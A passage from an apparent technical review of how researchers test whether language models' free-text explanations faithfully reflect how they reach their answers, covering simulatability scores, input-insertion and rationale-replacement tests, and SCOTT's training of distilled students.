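The size of the effect is uncertain. Retraining everything from two other random starting points gave SNLI scores of −5.55 and −4.66, so the original −15.83 is about three times as large in magnitude. The CommonsenseQA scores from retraining were −5.38 and −3.53. All six scores, including the two original ones, are negative, which is stronger evidence of a negative effect than any single score.

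The comparison with distilled students is also indirect. Hsieh and colleagues trained T5 models of the same size, but on rationales from PaLM, which may be more consistent in style and quality than those of crowd workers. The SNLI models in the table were trained on only a tenth of the training data. Both experiments used models that are several years old. A stronger student might write rationales that fit its answers more often, simply because it gets both right.

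### Ratings by people, and agreement with people

For 200 items from each dataset, Hase and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate from 1 to 5 how well an explanation supported the chosen answer, whether or not it was literally true. The ratings did not follow item-level LAS, which is +1 when an explanation corrects the observer, −1 when it misleads the observer, and 0 otherwise.

Leakage, where the observer can guess the answer from the explanation, was the best predictor of a high rating. On SNLI, explanations that leaked the answer averaged 3.21, against 3.02 for the rest. On CommonsenseQA, the averages were 2.58 and 2.44. These differences are small, but leakage predicted ratings better than the observer's success with the full input did. Raters apparently reward explanations partly for giving away the answer, which should lower confidence in high ratings such as those for Narang and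 colleagues' T5 explanations.

To check the automatic observer, three of the researchers did its task on 600 items, using human explanations and those of the best serial model. Their judgements of leakage had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the observer's, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. For item-level LAS the correlation was only 0.29. Many disagreements arose because an explanation changed the automatic observer's prediction but not the person's. Explanations misled the automatic observer on 85 items, and the researchers agreed with it on 23 of these.

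This check did not include the multi-task models. Their negative scores show that their explanations mislead another T5, but it is unknown whether the explanations would mislead a person as often.

### Predicting answers to changed inputs

A person who reads an explanation usually already has the model's answer, but doesn't know how the model will behave next time. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested this by giving people a changed version of an input and asking them to predict the model's answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to free-text explanations and called it counterfactual simulatability. This test avoids the simplest kind of leakage, because an explanation that states the answer to the original input does not state the answer to the changed one.

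In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, and explained that, for religious reasons, people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but when asked, GPT-4 answered "no". Its explanation was sensible and factually correct, but gave the reader a false idea of how it would answer the second question.

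The procedure has four steps. A language model reads the explanation and writes several related questions. An observer decides what answer the explanation implies for each one, using ordinary common sense where the explanation is silent, and sets aside any question for which it implies nothing. The tested model then answers the remaining questions, which form a set C. Finally, the researchers calculate two measures:

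precision = share of questions in C where the observer's answer matches the model's

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions in C

Precision measures whether an explanation leads to correct predictions, and generality measures how varied those predictions are. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it applies to more kinds of question. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between precision and generality.

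In the guitar example, this test can detect a mismatch between the student's explanation and its behaviour only if the changed pairs remove the word the student relies on. Suppose the student relies on "nobody" but writes "Playing guitar is making music". If the premise becomes "A woman is playing guitar in a park", a reader expects "contradiction" again. The student gives that answer because the hypothesis still contains "nobody", so the reader's prediction is right for the wrong reason. If the hypothesis instead becomes "The stage is silent", the reader still expects "contradiction", but the student might answer "neutral" because "nobody" is gone. If it does, eight changed pairs of the first kind and two of the second would give a precision of 80%. The same student could score 100% or 0% on a different set of changed pairs.

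Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that need several facts, and on choosing, from two replies to a post, the one people had preferred. People were the observers for the first task, and GPT-4 was the observer for the second. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

| Task | Model | Precision, explanation before answer | Precision, explanation after answer |
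|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions | GPT-4 | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Preferred replies | GPT-3.5 | 86.3% | 85.2% |
| Preferred replies | GPT-4 | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Random guesses would match a yes-or-no answer about half the time, so 80% leaves many errors. The table also has no column for an observer who doesn't see the explanation, so some of the correct predictions may not be due to it. Precision does drop when explanations are bad, falling from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers made a model defend an answer it had not chosen. But plausibility ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02), so training models to write explanations that people like may not make the models more predictable.

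*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* supplies the missing comparison. Its 7,000 pairs of inputs come from real records, such as two patients who differ in one or two respects, and its observers predict the second answer with and without the explanation of the first. To allow for observers that are already accurate, it divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

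For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, removing about 35% of their errors. Across 18 models, the share of errors removed ranged from 11% to 37%.

Some explanations did much worse than the average. Between about 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. The smallest model examined, with 0.6 billion parameters, had the highest rate. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that it would avoid intervening when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men, contrary to its explanation.

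### People gain confidence faster than accuracy

The observers in that study were models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared people with model judges on the same kind of yes-or-no questions. They suspected that the choice of follow-up questions affects the result, so they used seven sets. Language models wrote three of the sets. The researchers built the other four by making specific changes, such as replacing a word with a near-synonym, turning "all birds" into "some birds", adding background facts, or reversing an assumption in the question.

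Twenty-eight volunteers predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. With 100 questions in each set, a two-point difference could easily be due to chance. The accuracy figures do little to justify the much larger increase in confidence.

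With the explanation, people's accuracy rose by six points when the follow-up question added background facts, but fell by two on questions GPT-3.5 had written. When the follow-up reversed an assumption, people were right only 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it. Their comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, and was of little use when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation had not discussed. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

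Explanations helped the model judges far more than people, raising the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger judge's by about 15. Part of this difference may come from the rules, since the judges seem to have been free to decline when they thought the evidence did not support a prediction, whereas people had to guess. On the questions that both answered, the judges' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. A developer who tests a student's rationales on a model judge may therefore overestimate how much they will help users.

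### Better predictions without the mechanism

Hong and Roth state that their gains do not show that the explanations are faithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests how much an explanation can help an observer predict a model when it comes from another model with no access to the first one's computation. The researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer.

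| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanations | Normalised gain, another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The substitutes provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. A sensible reason for an answer tells an observer a lot about what any competent model would do in a similar case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* emphasises the remaining 1.7 to 4.3 points, by which models' own explanations did better, and takes this advantage as evidence that models have some self-knowledge. The advantage is consistent across model families and may well be real, but it is the only part of the gain that this comparison can link to self-knowledge, so the full gain is a poor measure of faithfulness.

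An explanation can influence the model's answer only if it is written first. Yet Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in precision between explanations written before the answer and those written after it, and Hong and Roth's judges gained slightly more from those written after. A developer therefore cannot tell from a simulatability score whether a student uses its rationale.

An explanation can also be faithful without helping an observer predict the model. Chen and colleagues point out that a complete list of a model's parameters is perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to predict an answer.

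### What the observer brings to the test

The same explanations can score very differently depending on the observer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, they raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B by 11.9 points and that of Gemini 3 Flash by 4.8, a smaller gain partly because Gemini predicted better without them. Part of each gain also comes from correcting the observer's own errors. Without explanations, observers in this study too often predicted that a model would change its answer. Hong and Roth's judges often repeated the model's first answer, and explanations reduced this tendency too, most of all when the first answer was wrong.

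Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, point out that using a model as the observer assumes it reasons about the task much as the tested model does. They also found that the observer's general training makes it hard to separate what the explanation contributed to the score from what the observer had already learned. Scores were more stable when they used observers without that training.

It is harder to tell whether an explanation helped when the observer can do the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to study a few examples with explanations and then predict the labels a text classifier would give to new texts. The classifier had got half of the test items wrong, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Some observers scored above 70% with no information about the classifier,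 having seen only the task description and the class names. To score that high, they must have predicted more than 40% of the classifier's errors, even if they also predicted all of its correct labels.

Explanations then added little, whether they were rationales, feature attributions or descriptions of concepts inside the classifier. They usually helped slightly, but one of the four observers did worse with them. Descriptions of very different quality could also get the same score. To distinguish dentists from physicians and surgeons, one method associated "dentist" with teeth and dentistry, while another gave academic terms such as "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against it, yet both scored 71.2%.

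Renaming the classes "Class_0" and "Class_1" stops an observer from answering from its own knowledge, but brings leakage back. Poché and colleagues included a control explanation that revealed only which real class each code stood for, and it beat every genuine concept-based method. The observers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations, though they might also be better at solving the task without them.

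*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) trains a small model to imitate a larger model's answers, with and without the larger model's explanations, and tests whether the explanations improve the imitation on changed questions. The results differed from those of a judge that only reads the explanations, so an explanation may be good training material but of little help to someone who reads it once.

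Poché and colleagues recommend using several observers, including a baseline that only leaks the label, and testing more often on the model's errors, where general knowledge of the task helps less. For a student trained on SNLI, useful items would include the sleeping man and "Nobody is making music". An observer who trusts a good rationale will predict "entailment" here, but a student that relies on the word "nobody" will answer "contradiction".

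## Testing explanations by changing the input, the rationale or the model

A student's rationales can help an observer predict its answers even if the student never uses them. To test whether the rationales are connected to how the student answers, researchers change the input, the rationale or the model and check whether the answer and the explanation respond as they should.

### Inserting a word into the input

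If adding a word to an input changes a model's answer, the word presumably mattered, and a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues turned this idea into a test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). In one of their examples, the premise describes a man in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral" and explained "Not all men are tall". When the hypothesis became "A tall person in a blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction", which is reasonable because the suit is black. But its new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", failed the test because it didn't mention "blue".

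The researchers searched for words to insert in two ways. The first was to put random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. The second used an editor, a T5 model trained to fill gaps in a text so that the text fits a given label. They gave the editor a label that the tested model had not chosen, and it proposed words that might lead the tested model to that label. Each method tried four insertions at each of four positions.

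Failures can be counted in two ways. Suppose researchers edit 1,000 inputs, the answer changes on 200 of them, and 60 of the new explanations omit the inserted word:

failures among changed answers = 60 / 200 = 30%

failures among all inputs = 60 / 1,000 = 6%

The first figure measures how often explanations omit a word that changed the answer. The second also depends on how often the student's answers change. If another student changed only 20 answers and its explanations omitted the word in 12 of those cases, it would score 60% on the first measure and 1.2% on the second. Its explanations would be twice as likely to omit the word, yet it would look better on the second measure, with a score one-fifth as high.

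The 800 inputs on which the answer stayed the same provide no evidence either way, even if the student's confidence fell from 95% to 55%. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes a version of the test for fact-checking that uses such cases. It measures whether explanations mention the inserted word more often when the model's uncertainty changes more.

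Atanasova and colleagues used T5-Base models to test the four designs that Hase and colleagues had compared. Besides e-SNLI and CoS-E, they used ComVE, a dataset in which a model picks which of two sentences contradicts common sense. The table combines the results for random words with those for words the editor suggested.

| Design | Answer changed, e-SNLI | Failures among changed answers, e-SNLI | Failures among all inputs, e-SNLI | Failures among all inputs, CoS-E | Failures among all inputs, ComVE |
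|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task, written from the input alone | 64.98% | 53.29% | 34.63% | 51.06% | 48.20% |
| Multi-task, written from the input and the label | 63.84% | 48.63% | 31.05% | 48.62% | 42.90% |
| Serial, one explanation | 61.15% | 58.27% | 35.63% | 59.04% | 48.70% |
| Serial, one explanation per answer | 67.31% | 55.03% | 37.04% | 52.02% | 51.90% |

These rates come from a search for failures, in which an input counts as a failure if any one of its 32 or so edits produces a silent explanation. The researchers note that trying more insertions could raise them. The 35% for e-SNLI therefore doesn't mean that about a third of the explanations a user would normally see are unfaithful.

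On all three datasets, a multi-task design had the lowest failure rate, although serial designs might be expected to do better because their labels can depend on the explanations. The differences are small, and Atanasova and colleagues found no consistent ranking across their tests. The insertion test also checks only whether an explanation mentions the inserted word, not whether the label depends on the explanation.

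An explanation that omits the inserted word may still be faithful. The insertion could make the model rely on another part of the input, which the explanation then correctly cites. Atanasova and colleagues assumed that this was rare but did not check. They also accept that an explanation can give just one of several real reasons. Some of the edited inputs are odd, such as a hypothesis about singing along with "a semi-formal drummer", and it is unclear what a good explanation of the model's answer would be in those cases.

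Mentioning the word that decided the answer is also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Suppose a student that relies on "nobody" labels the guitar pair "contradiction" and writes "A man playing guitar is not nobody". The explanation mentions "nobody", but wrongly implies that the student compared it with the premise.

### Reducing omissions, or reducing changes

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, used the random-adjective version of the test to evaluate a method they call G-TEx. They train a model on labels alone and use its attention weights, which control how much it draws on each word, to pick the words that seem to matter most. They connect these words in a graph and feed the graph into a model that writes a label followed by an explanation. They hope the explanation will discuss the words that led to the label.

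The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with G-TEx, using the kind of highlight that gave the lowest overall failure rate for each dataset. The share of changed answers is calculated from the other two figures, so it is approximate.

| Data | Model | Answer changed | Failures among changed answers | Failures among all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | T5-large, ordinary | 37% | 47.70% | 17.68% |
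| e-SNLI | T5-large, G-TEx | 30% | 33.25% | 10.08% |
| e-SNLI | BART-large, ordinary | 39% | 57.71% | 22.52% |
| e-SNLI | BART-large, G-TEx | 32% | 45.17% | 14.64% |
| ComVE | T5-large, ordinary | 75% | 92.37% | 68.96% |
| ComVE | T5-large, G-TEx | 63% | 90.53% | 57.48% |
| ComVE | BART-large, ordinary | 77% | 91.09% | 70.50% |
| ComVE | BART-large, G-TEx | 66% | 87.91% | 58.32% |

On e-SNLI, the explanations mentioned the inserted word more often. On ComVE, the overall rate of unfaithful explanations fell by 11 or 12 points, mainly because the models changed their answers less often. When they did change an answer, the explanation still omitted the inserted word about nine times in ten. Yuan and colleagues count both results as gains in faithfulness, but the ComVE result mostly reflects more stable answers.

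Even the e-SNLI result could be due to copying. A model that copies more of the input into its explanations will mention inserted words more often, whether or not they influenced its answer.

### Building new inputs from the stated reason

If a model really relies on the reason it states, it should give the same answer when given only that reason. Atanasova and colleagues used this as their second test. Many e-SNLI explanations follow templates such as "X is the same as Y", so the researchers used X as a new premise and Y as a new hypothesis. One model had answered "neutral" and written "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". Given the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat", it answered "entailment", contradicting its explanation.

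The researchers could rebuild only 39% to 45% of the e-SNLI items, because both parts of the rationale had to be sentences with a subject and a verb. "Playing guitar is making music" would not qualify, since "playing guitar" has no subject. Failures made up 7.7% to 9.7% of all items, or between a sixth and a quarter of the rebuilt ones.

On ComVE, the researchers replaced the sensible sentence with the model's own explanation. Given "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", one model had correctly rejected the second because "Monkeys have short necks". When it had to choose between that explanation and "Monkeys have long necks", it rejected the explanation. Such failures occurred on 22.7% to 40.3% of the items. The multi-task design that did best on ComVE when the researchers inserted words did worst on this test, so a developer's choice of design could depend on which test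 they used.

A student might also give a different answer because the rebuilt input looks unlike anything in its training data. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* reduces this problem by changing only the part of the hypothesis that the explanation discusses. The 2022 paper treats an explanation as a statement about two terms, A and B, and works out what should happen when one replaces the other:

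| Original answer | What the explanation states | Expected answer after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A is the same as B | Entailment |
| Contradiction | A is not B | Entailment |
| Neutral | A does not imply B | Entailment with A in the hypothesis, neutral with B |

For example, suppose the premise is "A man is playing guitar on stage", the hypothesis is "A man is asleep on stage", and the explanation of "contradiction" is "Playing guitar is not being asleep". Replacing "asleep" with "playing guitar" makes the hypothesis identical to the premise. If the student still answers "contradiction", it isn't applying the distinction in its explanation. The rule for contradictions assumes that the explanation names the only thing wrong with the hypothesis. It isn't strictly logical, because two things can each differ from a third without being the same.

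The score is 1 minus the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the expected answer. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote the new hypotheses after seeing a few worked examples. The researchers checked the score on hypotheses that people had rewritten, testing whether it was higher when the model agreed with human labels than when it disagreed. Separation between these two cases, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is none, ranged from 0.58 to 0.75 for versions of the score, compared with 0.41 to 0.59 for leakage-adjusted simulatability.

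That comparison favours the new score, since the check resembles how the score is calculated. The researchers also removed items where people's own labels did not follow the explanation's logic, and results without this filter were negative. They had more success with deliberately bad explanations. When the explanation generator received only the label, the new score fell, while leakage-adjusted simulatability rose slightly.

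These experiments used a separate generator to explain a classifier whose premises were images. The method would also work for a student that explains itself, but it can miss shortcuts. If a student has learned to answer "contradiction" whenever "asleep" appears, replacing that word removes both the shortcut's trigger and the stated reason. The student may then answer "entailment", as expected, without having compared the two sentences.

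### Replacing the rationale while the input stays fixed

In a rationale-first student, the input x can affect the answer y directly or through the rationale r. Bao and colleagues separated the two paths by changing either the reasoning or the instructions and holding the other fixed. For a single answer, the effect of the rationale is the change in the answer's probability when another rationale, r′, replaces r:

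effect of the rationale = P(y | x, r) − P(y | x, r′)

The student sees the same input both times, so any difference must come from the change in the rationale. For the direct effect, the input changes to x′ and the rationale stays the same:

direct effect of the input = P(y | x, r) − P(y | x′, r)

The two invented students from earlier illustrate the difference. One calculates the log-odds of "contradiction" as 3S + R and the other as S + 3R, where S is the direction of the shortcut and R is the direction of the rationale. Both start with S = R = +1.

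| Student | Probability of "contradiction" | After reversing the rationale | After reversing the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3S + R | 98% | 88% | 12% |
| S + 3R | 98% | 12% | 88% |

The rationale's effect is 10 percentage points for the first student and 86 for the second, although their rationales match their answers equally well on this input. The rationale's effect is zero by design for a multi-task student and for a label-first student that has already written its label. In a free-text pipeline, the direct effect is zero by design.

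The result also depends on what replaces the rationale. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes four changes that earlier researchers made to the reasoning of large models: cutting it short, inserting a mistake, rewording the beginning, or replacing it all with dots. If the answer depends on the argument, rewording should not change the answer, but the other three changes often should. SCOTT's developers used perturbed rationales to check whether their training method had worked.

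An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignores its reasoning. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that these tests assume the model needs its reasoning to answer correctly. If it can answer almost as well without the reasoning, the result doesn't show whether it normally relies on the reasoning or on the question. For example, a student model given only "Playing guitar is" may be able to complete the thought and still answer "contradiction", even if it uses the full sentence when it has one.

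A changed answer can also mislead, because the student may have copied the verdict in the new rationale without using any reason. This could happen if "It is a contradiction to say that nobody is making music" were replaced with "It is possible that nobody is making music". To check, a researcher could also try a rationale that keeps the original verdict but gives an irrelevant reason. If the answer stays the same, the student is probably using only the rationale's conclusion.

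Nor can the test rule out that a shortcut such as "nobody" led the student to write the rationale in the first place.

### Editing an explanation that came after the answer

Researchers also apply a form of this test to explanations that a model writes after answering. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, studied prompts that include a few solved examples with explanations. They scored the explanations for faithfulness to find out whether more faithful ones make better examples.

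In one of their two scoring methods, a model edits its own explanation as little as possible to make it support a different answer. In a separate session, the model answers the original question again, given the edited explanation. The original explanation counts as faithful if the model gives the answer that the edited version supports, and as unfaithful otherwise.

This test shows whether a model will follow a text it is given. It doesn't show that the text led to the original answer, which the model gave before the explanation existed. When a model had got a question wrong, the researchers had it write a new explanation for the correct answer. The model might follow an edited version of that explanation, but the explanation can't describe how it reached its mistaken answer.

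The other method averages three scores, which measure whether the explanation contains enough information to answer questions about itself, whether the model's answer changes when the explanation is rewritten to support a different answer, and whether the model detects that it lacks information when important words are missing. Across four models and six datasets, the two methods gave conflicting results for half of the explanations.

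Part of this disagreement comes from the cut-off. The averaged score has no natural boundary between faithful and unfaithful, so Dhaini and colleagues counted an explanation as faithful if it scored at or above the 75th percentile for its dataset. About a quarter of explanations should pass, but many more can pass if their scores tie at the cut-off. This must have happened with the Mistral model on school mathematics, where 158 of 250 explanations passed this test but failed the edited-explanation test.

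The choice of method still affected accuracy. Selecting explanations that passed the edited-explanation test raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics by 37 points over random selection, but lowered Mistral's by 41. Selecting by the averaged score raised Llama's accuracy by 35 points and lowered Mistral's by 6. Averaged over all datasets and models, each method raised accuracy by only about one point.

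### Adding noise and masking words

Another approach checks whether the label and the rationale depend on the same things inside the model. If they do, damage that affects one should affect the other. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this in two ways on label-first T5-Base models trained on e-SNLI and the two versions of CoS-E.

For the first test, robustness equivalence, they added random noise to the numbers that represent each input word. They increased the variance of the noise in steps and recorded when labels began to change and when rationales got worse. If the noise made the rationale much worse but left the label unchanged, or the reverse, that would suggest the two were not strongly connected.

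On CoS-E version 1.0, both remained stable up to a noise variance of 15 and broke down by 20. For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the model still answered "have fun" at 15 and gave a suitable reason. At 20, it failed to answer and wrote "a hamburger is a hamburger". The other datasets gave similar results.

A model should pass this test, but passing is easy. The label and the rationale both come from the same noisy input, so enough noise will ruin both, even if they are otherwise unrelated. A label-first student also conditions its rationale on its label, so a nonsensical label can produce a nonsensical rationale. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* makes the related objection that a generator would do well if it wrote something different for each label, whether or not its explanations were faithful.

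There is also a measurement problem. Wiegreffe and colleagues judged rationales by how much they helped a second model find the correct answer. Even without noise, the student's rationales lowered that model's accuracy on CoS-E version 1.0 by about 6 points. Adding noise lowered accuracy further until the variance reached 20. Beyond that, accuracy began to recover, apparently because the second model learned nothing from gibberish and relied on the question instead. The researchers therefore treated the lowest point as the start of the breakdown.

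Their second test, feature importance agreement, asks whether the same input words matter for both outputs. It uses the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in a word's representation would change the model's output. The procedure has three steps:

1. Score every input word by its gradient for the label, and separately by its gradient for the rationale.
2. Mask the 10%, 20% or 30% of words that matter most for one output, and train a new model on the masked data.
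3. Check whether the other output gets worse than it does after masking the same number of random words.

On all three datasets, masking the words that mattered for the label harmed the rationales more than masking random words did. Masking the words that mattered for the rationale also lowered label accuracy, though by less than masking the words that mattered for the label did.

The label and the rationale can depend on the same word for different reasons. For the guitar pair, "nobody" might matter for the label because it is a shortcut, and for the rationale because the student needs it to write a sensible sentence. The student would pass even though its rationale misdescribed how it chose the label. Because the test trains new models, it also partly measures which words are informative in the dataset, and those words are likely to help with both tasks whether or not the tasks are connected.

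Wiegreffe and colleagues say both properties are necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Parcalabescu and Frank add that the tests only loosely define how similar the label and rationale must be, and that the researchers did not justify several design choices well or test alternatives.

### Unlearning a reasoning step

Deleting a step such as "Playing guitar is making music" from a rationale can leave that knowledge in the student model's parameters, so the model may still use it. A 2025 method by Tutek and colleagues tries to remove the knowledge from the parameters. As Sun describes it, the researchers make the model unlearn what a reasoning step states and then check whether its answer changes as expected.

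If a student model still answered "contradiction" after unlearning that playing guitar is making music, it would not have needed the stated reason to reach that answer. It might have been relying on the word "nobody", or it might have had a second good reason, in which case its rationale was incomplete but not false.

If the answer changes, a researcher would also need to confirm that the student can still answer related questions that don't depend on the unlearned fact, because training that removes one fact may damage others. If the student can no longer answer any question about music, the changed answer is weak evidence that it relied on this particular step.

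Sun also reports an experiment on whether unlearning measures the same thing as tests that change the input or the rationale. The researchers sampled several pieces of reasoning from a model, scored them with one test, and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring ones. They then scored the trained model with the other tests. If all the tests measured the same property, improving the model on one should improve it on the rest.

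Across three medium-sized models, two question-answering datasets and six measures, gains on one test that changed the text usually did not carry over to another. Training towards better results on the unlearning test brought more consistent gains, both on tests that change the text and on those that change the model. This favours the unlearning test, but the models reasoned at length about science and logic questions, and a small classifier that writes one sentence may behave differently.

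### Consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank object that most of these tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with one another, rather than faithfulness. The tests compare only what a model writes before and after a change, and do not examine the process that produced it. A model could learn to give consistent answers and explanations while producing them by separate processes, or it could use the same parameters for both and still contradict itself.

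To support the objection, they ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, and the results differed widely. Later studies by Sun and by Dhaini and colleagues found disagreement among other sets of tests. If the tests in each set measured the same property, their results would probably agree more closely, although noise could still make them differ.

Parcalabescu and Frank also propose a measure, CC-SHAP, which needs no edited inputs. It estimates how much each input word contributes to the answer by hiding different combinations of words and recording the change in the answer's probability. It then estimates in the same way how much each input word contributes to each word of the explanation, and compares the two patterns of contributions. This resembles feature importance agreement, but doesn't involve training new models. They call CC-SHAP a measure of self-consistency,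 and regard it as a small step towards a test of faithfulness.

Atanasova and colleagues concede part of the objection, writing that a model could pass both of their tests and still give unfaithful explanations. Dhaini and colleagues also accept that their scores do not directly reveal a model's hidden reasoning. One defence is that a test can be useful even if passing it does not prove that an explanation is faithful. If a student model's prediction on a rebuilt input contradicts its explanation, a user knows not to rely on that explanation, whatever happened inside the model. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

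The objection also applies more strongly to some tests than to others. Replacing a rationale while holding the input fixed tests the path from r to y. If the probability of the answer changes, the rationale affects it, and this can be established without inspecting the parameters. The experiment does not show how the student uses the rationale or why it wrote it. A test that only checks whether a new explanation mentions an inserted word provides no evidence that the explanation affects anything.

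A failed test also doesn't always prove that an explanation is unfaithful, because a student can omit an influence and still give a true reason, as Zaman and Srivastava argue about hints. The table lists the claim each test can provide evidence against and what remains possible if the student passes.

| Test | Claim that a failure counts against | What passing leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a word into the input | The explanation mentions what changed the answer | The explanation may misdescribe the word's role, and the answer may not depend on the explanation |
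| Rebuild the input from the reason | The stated reason is enough to produce the same answer | The student may have used something else on the original input |
| Replace a term in the hypothesis by logic | The student applies the relation it states | The replacement may have removed a shortcut |
| Replace the rationale and keep the input | The answer depends on the rationale | The student may use only the rationale's verdict, or may have written it because of a shortcut |
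| Edit the explanation and ask again | The model follows the explanation when given it as text | The original answer may have had nothing to do with it |
| Add noise | The label and rationale are closely connected inside the model | The noise may have ruined two separate processes |
| Mask important words | The label and rationale depend on the same words | They may use those words in different ways |
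| Unlearn a reasoning step | The answer needs the knowledge stated in the step | Unlearning may have damaged other knowledge that the answer needs |

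## Training students so that their answers follow their rationales

If tests show that a student's answers don't depend on its rationales, a developer can try to change this with further training. Researchers have tried either to make the answer depend on the rationale or to make the rationale report whatever the answer already depends on.

In the invented student that calculates 3S + R, the shortcut S, such as the word "nobody", decides the answer, and the rationale R affects only the student's confidence. Training the student to depend on its rationale would make its calculation more like S + 3R. If it wrote "A sleeping man is not making music" about the man on the empty stage, it would then answer "entailment". Training it to report its reasons accurately would change only the rationale. It would still wrongly answer "contradiction", but it would write "The hypothesis contains the word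 'nobody'".

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use "causal faithfulness" to mean that a model's answer depends on its rationale, and "explanatory faithfulness" to mean that the rationale accurately reports what led to the answer. Correcting a student by editing its rationales requires causal faithfulness. An auditor looking for shortcuts needs explanatory faithfulness, because the answer can depend on the rationale even when the word "nobody" in the input led the student to write that rationale.

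### SCOTT's diagnosis

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, made the first direct attempt to train distilled students so that their answers depend on their rationales. They began by reading 100 randomly chosen rationales that GPT-3 had written for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. They found 42% of the rationales added no information to the question and 37% did not justify the answer.

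A student trained on rationales that poorly support their answers can learn that the two are largely unrelated. Even with good rationales, it can learn shortcuts from the question to the answer. SCOTT therefore changes both how the teacher writes rationales and how the student learns from them.

### Getting the teacher to use the answer

The teacher was GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters. It received each question with the correct answer and a few worked examples, and wrote a rationale. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, the rationales were often uninformative. For example, to explain why someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries, the teacher wrote "The back is not a fruit".

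Wang and colleagues replaced this with contrastive decoding, which favours words that become more probable when the teacher knows the answer. For each candidate word t, it compares the word's probability given the correct answer a* with its probability given an altered answer a′, which is either blank or wrong:

growth(t) = log [ P(t | q, a*, earlier words) / P(t | q, a′, earlier words) ]

Here q is the question. The teacher then picks the word with the highest value of:

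log P(t | q, a*, earlier words) + growth(t)

Suppose the teacher's next word could be "back" or "spine". "Back" has a probability of 30% whether the teacher is given the correct answer or the wrong one, while "spine" has 20% given the correct answer and 5% given the wrong one. Greedy decoding picks "back". Contrastive decoding in effect multiplies each word's probability given the correct answer by the ratio of that probability to the one given the wrong answer. This gives 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 for "back" and 0.20 × 4 = 0.80 for "spine", so it picks "spine". In the real example, the teacher's new rationale began "The spine is needed to support the body".

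Three annotators rated rationales for 100 StrategyQA questions.

| How the teacher chose words | Grammatical | Adds information | Supports the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 99% | 65% | 48% |
| Contrast with a blank answer | 97% | 77% | 58% |
| Contrast with a wrong answer | 97% | 82% | 63% |

The annotators agreed with each other only moderately, and more than a third of the best rationales still did not support the answer. One rationale explained why a dozen pickles are not good for easing hypertension by saying that they contain half a gram of sodium and that the recommended daily intake is 2,400 milligrams. Half a gram is about a fifth of that intake, so it barely supports the answer.

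Contrastive decoding can also favour words that give the answer away, since these become much more probable when the teacher is given the answer. For example, the strawberry rationale ends by saying that such a person would not be able to pick them. The teacher also still has to justify an answer it was given. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) argues that a student learns to work backwards in the same way, even though it never sees the answer. In the paper's experiments, a teacher that was given the answer improved results by 2.0 points on science and 0.3 on mathematics, compared with 9.9 and 8.1 for a teacher that was not.

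### Training the student on reasons for wrong answers

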